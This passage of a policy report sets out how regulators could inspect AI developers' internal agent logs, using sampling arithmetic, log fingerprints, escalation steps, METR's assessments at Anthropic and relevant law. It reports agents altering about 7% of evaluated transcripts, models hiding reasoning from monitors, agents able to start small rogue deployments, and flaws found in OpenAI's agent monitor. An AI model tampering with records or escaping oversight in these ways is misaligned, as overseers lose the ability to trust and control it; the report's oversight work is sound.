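If the company's agents ran 100,000 sessions that month, the inspector has read 0.3% of them and seen only a small part of the know-how. The number she needs depends on how common violations are:

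| Share of sessions in breach | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Three hundred logs from many teams still contain a lot of technical detail. To check a rule on human direction, the inspector could read only the instruction that started each session and ask for the rest of the log when that instruction isn't enough to tell whether the session complied.

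Giving every session the same chance of being sampled is a poor way to find a single serious violation. If one session in 100,000 broke the rule, a sample of 300 would have a 0.3% chance of including it. But an important experiment is likely to use a lot of compute, so the inspector could pick chip-hours at random and read the sessions they belong to. If the forbidden session used 2% of all agent compute, 300 random picks would have a 99.8% chance of finding it. Splitting the work into many small sessions wouldn't help the company hide it, because together they would still use 2% of the compute.

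Harack and colleagues suggest that inspectors choose their sample only after the developer has committed to its records. To do this, the company could send the regulator a digital fingerprint of each log as soon as the session ends. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file, and the regulator can't reconstruct the log from it. If the company later edits a log that the inspector picks, the file will produce a different code, which reveals the change. Cankaya's system uses the same principle and keeps confidential data inside the developer's building. Cryptographic proofs of how a company used its compute may one day further reduce what it has to disclose.

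Sampling can deter violations that the inspector never sees. Cankaya points out that an organisation cheating in secret has to escape detection in every random sample, since being caught once is enough to expose it. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the cost of getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If a violation is worth $50 million to a company, a penalty of about $53 million is enough at a 95% chance of detection. At a 5% chance, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion.

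### A complete log and a capable reader

All of these calculations require a complete log. An inspector can check for missing sessions by comparing the log with compute totals. Suppose the ledger records 10 million chip-hours of agent use, but the logged sessions account for only 9.2 million. If every violation is in the missing 8%, she could read every logged session and find none. She should get an explanation for the gap before relying on a sample.

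A logged session can also be recorded inaccurately. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that, after the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, METR found that agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A fingerprint taken at the end of a session would not reveal a change the agent had made during it, so the company would have to keep the logging software where its agents can't reach it.

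The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models' visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable record. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) explains that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out the steps and have more control over what they write. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more intelligent. An inspector should therefore give more weight to the commands an agent ran and the files it changed than to the reasons it gave.

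Finding a violation also requires a reader who can recognise one. Even someone who reads the code may be unable to tell whether a change to the training data was capability research or safety work. METR found that much of the confidential evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. A regulator's staff may find such evidence harder to interpret than these specialists did.

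A sample is less likely to reveal violations if the reader fails to recognize some of them. If 1% of sessions break the rule but she notices only half of the violations she reads, her chance of finding at least one in 300 sessions is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or 78%. She would have to read 598 sessions to get back to 95%. If she notices one violation in ten, her chance with 300 sessions falls to 26%. Hiring a better reader may therefore protect more secrets than limiting the number of logs, because an expert can reach the same confidence with a smaller sample. The regulator could measure its readers' skill by mixing known violations into the files.

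A company might also try to overwhelm inspectors. To prevent this, Harack and colleagues suggest that agreements limit how many declarations a party may submit and how complicated they may be.

### What to do with an alarm

Any check sensitive enough to catch violations will also flag some companies that have done nothing wrong. Suppose 5% of companies are in breach, and a test catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 inspections:

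| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In breach | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not in breach | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| **Total** | **135** | **865** | **1,000** |

Only 40 of the 135 flags, about 30%, are correct. Most flagged companies are innocent because innocent companies far outnumber those in breach. A flag therefore justifies a closer look but not a penalty. A pass is more reliable, since only about 1% of the companies that passed were in breach.

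Nobody knows what share of companies would break such a rule, and that share greatly affects how often the same test's flags would be correct. About 7% of flags would be correct if 1% of companies were in breach, compared with about 67% if 20% were.

A second test can sort the flagged companies. If it is equally accurate and independent of the first, it will flag 32 of the 40 real violators again and about 10 of the 95 innocent companies. A company that fails both tests has about a 77% chance of being in breach. However, the second test misses eight of the violators that the first one caught, so the two tests together miss 18 of the original 50. A regulator who uses a cheap, broad test first should set it to catch as many violations as possible, then use the more revealing second test to clear the innocent.

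Cankaya writes that a mismatch in the data can come from cheating, a machine malfunction or a mistake in the inspector's software, and that the mismatch alone doesn't show which. If the two sides haven't agreed in advance how to respond, the inspector may treat every technical fault as a violation, and the agreement will quickly collapse. Or the company may dismiss every mismatch as a fault, which leaves it little reason to fear detection. He proposes that both sides agree on steps of increasing disclosure that continue until they can attribute the problem to error or intent.

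The inspector might first ask the hypothetical developer to explain the 6 million chip-hours missing from its ledger, and check whether the meter was accurate. If the gap remained, she could compare the electricity readings with the times of individual jobs to find out when the extra work took place. She could then interview the people on duty and read a few logs from that time, without reading the rest of the month's research.

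## What outside evaluators learned from deep access to AI companies

METR's work inside Anthropic in the second half of 2026 is probably the closest real example of such an inspection. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic showed METR far more than coarse records, then decided what the public could read. This work provides some direct evidence of what confidential information adds to an outsider's judgment.

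### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team was equal to about two and a half full-time people, so the work took roughly 28 person-weeks. They interviewed around 15 employees and studied internal data on test results, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR's own list of what it saw, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is more technical and includes metrics on the main stage of training and on reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, and forecasts of a future model's performance.

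*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and never asked to try the unreleased models itself. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

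A regulator that examined five developers this way twice a year would need about 275 person-weeks, or six full-time staff. The cost would be small for a government, but hiring six people who could understand the material might be much harder.

### How METR measured the speed of progress

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described the finding more broadly, saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

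The measurement METR could publish uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. In its main analysis, the score rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers possible error in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR added models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

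The scores of newer unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made a lasting change in Anthropic's pace look more likely. With only public models, Mowshowitz writes, someone could argue that Anthropic had made one sudden jump with its Mythos model and otherwise progressed at the usual pace. METR dated unreleased models by the day they became available to most Anthropic employees.

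An inspector could therefore learn a lot from a date and a test score for each internal model. A rival could not use them to work out how to train such a model, although it would learn how strong Anthropic's next product might be.

### Working out how much AI contributed

The index can't show why progress sped up. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's figures to mean that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. The arithmetic is simple if AI gets credit for 80% of the extra speed:

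1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

Anthropic staff disagreed on the cause. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff voted with emoji on how much faster the best internal model made them at their own work. The average answer in October was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

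A twelvefold gain for researchers could be consistent with a mere doubling of overall progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, explains why. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that models improve both because developers use more compute and because they find better methods. Suppose better methods used to provide a share *a* of total progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate. For total progress to double, methods must improve *m* times as fast, where:

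(1 − *a*) + *a* × *m* = 2, so *m* = 1 + 1/*a*

Methods would have to improve three times as fast if they provided half of past progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they provided two-thirds. Those results match Cotra's range, which she widens to between two and three to allow for uncertainty about METR's findings.

Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally and that AI speeds up only the labour. Labour then has to speed up by *m* squared, or four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research moves faster, so Cotra's rough guess for the gain needed today is about ten times. This is close to the Slack polls' result.

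The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because small changes in the assumptions change the answer a lot. Using Tadepalli's weight of 0.55 for labour lowers the range from 4–9 to 3.5–7.4, and faster growth in compute for experiments would lower it further. To choose between such models, an outsider would want to know how quickly Anthropic's methods were improving and how much compute its experiments used. Anthropic redacted evidence including METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and, as Cotra notes, METR's reasons for thinking that AI is responsible for most of the current speed.

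### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's agreement. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table's descriptions had to be vague because METR found some redactions hard to explain without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to leave out.

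Bot Mutiny lists the main redacted items in METR's table. The version below adds two kinds of evidence that METR was able to publish. The last two columns are judgments about what such evidence would normally contain.

| Evidence | Published? | Know-how or coarse figure? | What a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index scores, including those of unreleased models | Yes | Coarse figure | How strong the next product may be |
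| Staff polls on their own speed | Yes | Coarse figure | Very little |
| Key intermediate measures | No | Could be either | Which parts of training are improving |
| Estimates of algorithmic progress | No | Coarse figure, unless broken down by technique | How much better its own methods could be |
| Details of bottlenecks | No | Probably some know-how | Which problems are worth solving first |
| Details of forecasts | No | Coarse figure, if they give only dates and scores | When to expect a stronger model |

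Much of what Anthropic withheld may therefore have been numbers that revealed no technique. A rival might learn from such a number that better methods exist, but it would still have to find them. Details of bottlenecks could help it more directly. If the invented developer's runs keep stalling because its programming exercises are too easy, a rival that learned this could start writing harder ones immediately.

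Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, publicly defended the redactions. Brinsa reports that he accepted they would make METR's work harder for outsiders to verify, but said the details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up their own research. This argument is plausible for the bottlenecks and some of the intermediate measures. It is less convincing for a single total, though even that can be commercially valuable to a competitor.

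Anthropic's redactions withheld evidence even from readers who had no use for its secrets. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion. The conclusion matters a great deal to a government deciding how urgently to act, but METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full evidence, but still thought the redactions were worth accepting if Anthropic would not otherwise have allowed a report at all.

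### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic was less definite with METR than with the public about how much AI had sped up its research. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version that METR read, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's best guess was slightly under two, and the company suspected that even this was an overestimate. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

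METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator pointed to a speedup of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public sentence's "less than two". Readers of that sentence could not tell whether the true speedup was closer to 1.4, which would fit about 17 months of progress at the old pace into a year, or to 1.97, which would fit nearly 24.

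According to Cotra, Anthropic's safety policy also uses a factor of two in its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Overall progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more compute or other inputs, caused the speedup. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. The company said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" it.

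The private wording doesn't seem to contain a trade secret. A rival could not train a better model by learning that the estimate was just under two. The figure might have encouraged it to run more agents of its own, but the public report already gave it reason to do so. Benzinga (2026) reported in August that the public version described the research as significantly faster and said Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to the company's products. Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information when METR published its findings in November, but the private wording still appeared, so by then, at least, the company didn't think it needed protecting.

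The public sentence was still a fair statement of Anthropic's best guess. Benzinga also noted that the company had become less confident because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further improvement. The public version left out how close the estimate was to the threshold, which a regulator could require a company to publish without asking for experiment logs.

Even a precise figure would not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. If only the speedup caused by AI counts, METR's estimates imply a figure of about 1.7, below the threshold of two. If the whole acceleration counts and AI need only be its plausible cause, the figure is about 1.9, and the margin of error easily includes two. The comparison period also matters because METR warned that Anthropic may have been progressing unusually slowly before late 2025. Whoever wrote the threshold could clarify which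 acceleration counts without access to any secrets.

### The February report

METR had found a different sort of problem in Anthropic's previous risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR's May review agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

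Some of the faults were basic. Anthropic had counted one missing answer in its staff survey as a negative answer. With only 16 people surveyed, one answer is 6% of the total. Anthropic's argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work itself. METR advised Anthropic to survey more people, offer more finely graded answers and report other evidence that might give an earlier warning.

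An inspector could have caught the counting error by checking the 16 completed questionnaires with names removed. Spotting the gap in the argument required understanding how automation might unfold but didn't require access to a training recipe, so a critical reader helped more here than further confidential information would have.

The February report also shows that the number of redactions is a poor measure of how much a company has withheld, because a company that only summarises its evidence has nothing to redact. In its updated review, METR noted that the report contained no specific redactions on which Anthropic had asked it to comment. Yet the report's argument relied heavily on material the public could not see, including internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and the survey.

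### Why four companies removed so little

METR's assessment of the risks from internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw written reasoning. Each also supplied private information about the model's capabilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR's public report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, states that no company removed anything important to the report's conclusions, except where the report explicitly notes it.

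The contrast is better explained by METR asking different questions than by differences in secrecy between companies. Secrecy differences can't be the only cause, because Anthropic took part in both exercises.

In the pilot, METR examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It looked for means, motive, and an opportunity that safeguards would not block. It concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down. METR expected that to change considerably within months as models improved.

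| | Pilot at four companies | Assessment at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Could agents escape human control? | How much is AI speeding up research? |
| Most relevant evidence | What models can do, how staff use them, how well monitoring works | Test scores, training metrics, progress in methods, bottlenecks |
| Who could misuse it | Mainly an attacker, or a badly behaved agent | Mainly a rival developer |
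| Redactions | None important beyond those the report notes | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

A rival would learn almost nothing about how to build a better model from a description of what an agent may do without permission and who would notice if it exceeded those limits. METR could also support its conclusions with tests of public models and documents the companies had already released. But to explain the speed of Anthropic's research, METR had to look at how the company was improving its models, which is the information a rival wants.

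A later exercise at OpenAI fits this explanation. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They published that they had found some, which told the public something important about oversight without OpenAI disclosing any training methods. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, though METR has not verified this.

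The pilot was not a clean comparison, however. Its public report covered four companies, and participants could have information about themselves made anonymous, which probably made them more willing to share it. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to the conclusions, and it admits that this judgment was subjective. The companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text. They could also leave the pilot without any announcement until they approved the use of their private information. A fifth company with more to hide could therefore have joined and dropped out after seeing the direction of the questions, without readers knowing.

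### What a volunteer can refuse

According to Bot Mutiny, METR had planned to check in the later assessment how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities research and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part before METR reached a conclusion. Anthropic was still willing to discuss its training metrics with outsiders in private. There is no evidence that the answer would have embarrassed the company, which had already published its own figure of 6% for safety research in one week of July. But an inspector enforcing a compute cap would need a record of how a company divides its compute.

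A company's power to refuse access also affects what an evaluator writes. METR acknowledged that it might lose future access to companies if it criticised Anthropic's redactions. In the pilot, it had been reluctant to challenge redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor very relevant to the main question. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. Those choices are reasonable for a nonprofit that depends on goodwill, but a regulator with legal powers would have less need to make them.

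METR had more independence in the pilot than under some earlier agreements, which had required it to submit reports for approval. The companies in the pilot could not veto the report as a whole. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made only small changes for accuracy or to add information. METR also controlled its methods and conclusions in its work at Anthropic in the autumn, but Anthropic decided which evidence the public saw.

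Neither project was meant to find rule violations. METR had no reason to match every job against an approval or to search for work that Anthropic hadn't recorded, and Anthropic had no penalty to avoid. Staff might have been less open about what was speeding up their work if they knew an honest answer could lead to a fine. The assessment therefore provides little evidence of how well the same access would work with a company that was trying to deceive evaluators.

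METR's measurement was also unusually difficult. Even after eleven weeks with the private evidence, METR could not rule out a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. If the law had set a limit of two, METR could not have proved that Anthropic broke it. More confidential information might not have helped much, since Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what the evidence meant. The problem may get worse as models become too capable for the tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on METR's evaluations of public models, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

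Finding out whether agents are running research on their own is easier. METR was able to report publicly that AI was not yet making highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, but that researchers saw "signs of life" suggesting such contributions might come soon. A researcher can tell an inspector that much without describing the contribution, and the inspector can then check the job's starting instruction and the record of who launched it.

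## Letting inspectors see trade secrets when they need to

An evaluator who works by invitation sees only what the company agrees to show. A regulator with legal powers could demand more, so it would need rules about when to do so. Most first alarms are likely to be false, so it makes sense to start with coarse records and open detailed ones only where something remains unexplained.

### Five steps from the ledger to the log

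The procedure below is a sketch, and its deadlines are suggestions. It specifies who may see trade secrets, what they may keep, and how the company can contest access.

| Step | What triggers it | Who sees what | What the inspector may take away | How the company can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing report | The calendar, or an event such as wider permissions for agents | Regulator's analysts see exact totals, run counts and approvals | The report | Ask to drop or coarsen a figure, but supply it meanwhile |
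| Written question | Records that don't match | One case officer sees the answer | The signed answer | Refuse a question outside the rule, with reasons |
| Staff interview | An answer that leaves the mismatch open or depends on purpose | Two inspectors hear people they chose | Notes without technical detail | Stop a question about technical settings |
| Random sample, read on site | Conflicting accounts, or a routine draw | One or two technical readers see selected logs | A verdict on each session | Cover specific passages |
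| Full access to one project | A probable breach, or missing or altered logs | Named readers see everything in that project | Findings; evidence stays under seal | Go to a judge before reading starts |

The hypothetical developer's ledger lists 6 million chip-hours as idle, although the electricity meter suggests the chips were busy. The inspector asks in writing which jobs ran on them. The company has five working days to reply, and a named executive signs the answer, so one person is responsible if it is false.

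Suppose the company replies that its agents were making practice problems for a customer product. To check what the work was for, the inspector picks two people from the duty roster and interviews them within another five days. A company lawyer may attend and object to a question about training settings, but may not answer for the employee. The company then has a day to mark technical details in the notes, and the inspector strikes them out unless the finding depends on them. METR used a similar mix of evidence in 2025, when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report using internal documents, written answers and staff interviews.

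If the two employees disagree, the inspector draws 300 agent sessions from the disputed nights. She reviews them on a company computer, in a room with no network connection and no phones. For 276 sessions, she can reach a verdict from the opening instruction alone. She reads the full logs of the other 24, which are 0.024% of that month's 100,000 sessions. She leaves with a form that gives each session's fingerprint, her verdict and a reason in plain words.

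The company may redact a passage, such as the share of mathematics that worked best. If the inspector thinks the redacted passage matters, a colleague with no other role in the case reads it and answers only her question about it. If the company redacts most of a log, it hasn't shown that the session complied, and the inspector should record "cannot tell" instead of a pass.

If several of the 24 logs show agents redesigning the data mix without human direction, that would justify opening the whole project, including its code and results, but an official outside the inspection team should have to approve it. Copies of the evidence could stay in encrypted storage at the company, with a key that neither side can use alone. The company can ask a judge to narrow the order before anyone starts reading. Its duty to preserve the records begins the day it receives the notice, whatever the judge later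 decides.

These steps take 30 working days, or six weeks: five days for the answer, five for interviews, ten for the sample and ten for the project. If the first warning came from a monthly report that was already a month old, more than ten weeks would pass before the inspector finished, and a 60-day wait for a new model would already have ended. A court case would take longer. The inspector therefore needs permission to skip steps when a whistleblower supplies specific evidence or when logs have disappeared.

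If inspectors looked at logs only after an alarm, a company whose totals always matched would never have to show anyone a log, even if its managers approved every request without reading it. Inspectors should therefore also take a few on-site samples a year without waiting for an alarm.

### A proposal with authors from OpenAI and Anthropic

People inside the industry have endorsed parts of this approach. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published on 28 September, argues that policymakers urgently need to see how far companies have automated their research. Its 22 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They write that existing reporting rules either cover internal research poorly or don't specify which indicators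 a company must report.

They ask governments to consider requiring standard reports, both to officials and to outside auditors, on three subjects:

- **The likelihood of runaway acceleration.** Companies would report what limits their progress and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers.
- **Its onset.** They would report the share of research contributions that AI makes and how fast their methods are becoming more efficient.
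- **Oversight.** They would report how they decide to give agents a larger role, where agents influence major research decisions, and any incidents.

Much of this is coarse, but the spending figures show why it could still be valuable. The paper's argument depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which measures whether a fully automated workforce would grow fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of new discoveries. Progress keeps accelerating if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Central estimates for three fields of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. At those values, with no other bottleneck, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

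The estimates are weak, though. In two of the three fields, the 90% range extends below 1, and they all use the number of published authors as a stand-in for research labour. Companies' spending records would allow better estimates without anyone needing to see a training recipe.

Chan, Winter and colleagues also suggest that policymakers consider placing auditors inside some companies to audit or supervise research. They cite two American models, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. They don't say which logs an auditor could open or what the auditor could take away. They warn that a government could misuse controls on research to hold back every company except a favoured one.

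Support from company insiders makes the proposal harder to dismiss as hostile to the industry, but it doesn't commit their employers to anything. The paper's lead author, Alan Chan, was blunter in person, telling reporters that outsiders can't fully rely on companies' own accounts of how safe their models are (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

Critics of embedded auditing object to the alarm behind it and to the people who would do the auditing. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) refers to "crank claims" that AI is poised to destroy humanity, and argues that evaluators share funders, board members and former employers with the industry they would examine. He was responding to a similar proposal from evaluators, not to the 22 authors' plan, but his objection to the evaluators would also apply to that plan if its auditors came from the same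 organisations.

### Who should do the reading

A regulator could send its own staff, hire an evaluator, or place auditors inside the company for months at a time.

| Reader | Main advantage | Main weakness | Consequence of leaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government staff | Can use legal powers and don't need the company's goodwill | Few have frontier research experience | Criminal penalties and loss of the job |
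| Hired evaluators | Technical skill and experience of several companies | May depend on the companies for future access | Mainly a contract claim and lost work |
| Embedded auditors | See work as it happens, on the company's own machines | May grow close to staff and see many projects at once | Depends on who employs them |

These arrangements can overlap. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors are government employees with offices at power plants, and the agency limits how long they can stay at one site so they don't become too attached to it.

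Skill is the hardest thing for a government to supply. The Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main body for testing AI models. METR reports that it alone raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Even well-paid specialists may struggle. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

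Hired evaluators have the skill, but critics question their independence. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some of them have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much work on AI risk. The evaluators have proposed their own standards. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would bar frontier companies from owning or governing the organisations that embed staff in those companies. It would also bar payment that depends on the findings and give evaluators full editorial control.

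Bak-Coleman (2026) writes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the employment check in AEF-1, the forum's more detailed standard, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that no such standard can remove evaluators' fear of losing future access. Job offers are a practical concern, since a member of METR's team received one from Anthropic during the autumn assessment. A law could require inspectors to report any offer at once and ban them from working for a frontier developer for a year or two afterwards. Having a regulator choose and pay the evaluator would also give the company less control over access.

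OpenAI's current pilots show what access companies grant when they set the terms. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced work with four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its agreement in unusual detail. The pilot gives Transluce six weeks on site with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models.

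Two of the terms would suit an inspection. First, Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will know what it couldn't examine. Second, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes to that committee. In a legal inspection, the regulator should receive the unredacted findings, and a judge should settle disputes.

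Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged employee-level access in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of groups but argues the pilot doesn't fulfil the pledge. Safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's four-month project, perhaps too much for the project to reach a conclusion.

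Employee-level access would be more than most inspections need. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for it because dangerous behaviour can arise during training, long before release. That makes sense for someone looking for unknown dangers, but an inspector checking whether a person approved a run needs less access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests something closer to an inspection, in which evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's specific safety claims.

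Enforcement may work best if a small government team chooses the cases and makes the decisions, while hired specialists read the logs and face the same penalties for leaking. Embedded auditors make more sense where a rule requires constant judgment, such as a waiting period with exemptions for safety work.

### How METR guards what it learns

People who see trade secrets also need habits that prevent accidental leaks. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels, from public to secret even within the organisation. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its output, and everyone refers to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda", even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses.

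Some of the slips it warns about are easy to overlook. The name of a calendar event can appear on a screen outside a meeting room. Telling someone that METR doesn't have access to a certain model also reveals information, because the listener can work out who does. Staff should not bet on public prediction markets about subjects they may have inside knowledge of, or make sweeping remarks, such as saying that no company is close to a certain capability.

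METR's approach to redaction lets readers judge a company's redactions without seeing the redacted text. For Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR received the unredacted text and assessed, among other things, how much the company had removed and whether its public reasons for the redactions were sound. A regulator's inspector could publish the same kind of assessment after an inspection.

These measures are mainly meant to prevent careless talk and limit the damage from a break-in. They might not stop a determined foreign intelligence service. In two notable security incidents at METR in 2026, attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Keeping secrets among a few people also means that fewer colleagues can catch a mistake in the analysis.

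### What the law already requires and protects

California's SB 53 comes closest to requiring a regular report on internal agents. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests. It doesn't require companies to report compute allocation or how much research their agents do, and it doesn't create inspectors to check the summaries.

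SB 53 also lets a company remove trade secrets from the documents it has to publish, but the company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. It must keep the unredacted version for five years, so an inspector could compare the two versions if another law gave her the right to see the original.

New York's legislature went further in the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. That version let state officials request a company's safety plan with only the redactions required by federal law, while the public would get a more heavily redacted copy. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee companies, which will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

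The European Union already has something like an escalation procedure. Companies that sign its code of practice send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models, and can leave sensitive details out of the published summaries. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access to source code. Before asking for access, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company, similar to the written-question step. The Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and to request only what they strictly need. But it mainly governs models that companies put on the European market, so it may do little about a research agent that a company uses only internally.

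In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and the employee loses their job. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets from people who request government records, and a company can sue to stop a planned release.

The Trade Secrets Act is written for government officers and employees, so it may not cover a hired evaluator or an inspector who has left to work for a rival company. The general law against stealing trade secrets covers both and allows up to ten years in prison, but prosecutors must prove that the person meant to benefit someone other than the owner. Congress closed this gap in the federal pesticide law, which punishes former officials as well as current ones and treats contractors as employees.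 An AI inspection law could copy both provisions.

A 2016 statute also gives employees immunity from liability under trade-secret law when they disclose a trade secret to an official in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation. A researcher at a frontier developer could therefore give an inspector an agent's log, which could justify going straight to a sample or a full project.

### Formulas, trading code and chemical weapons

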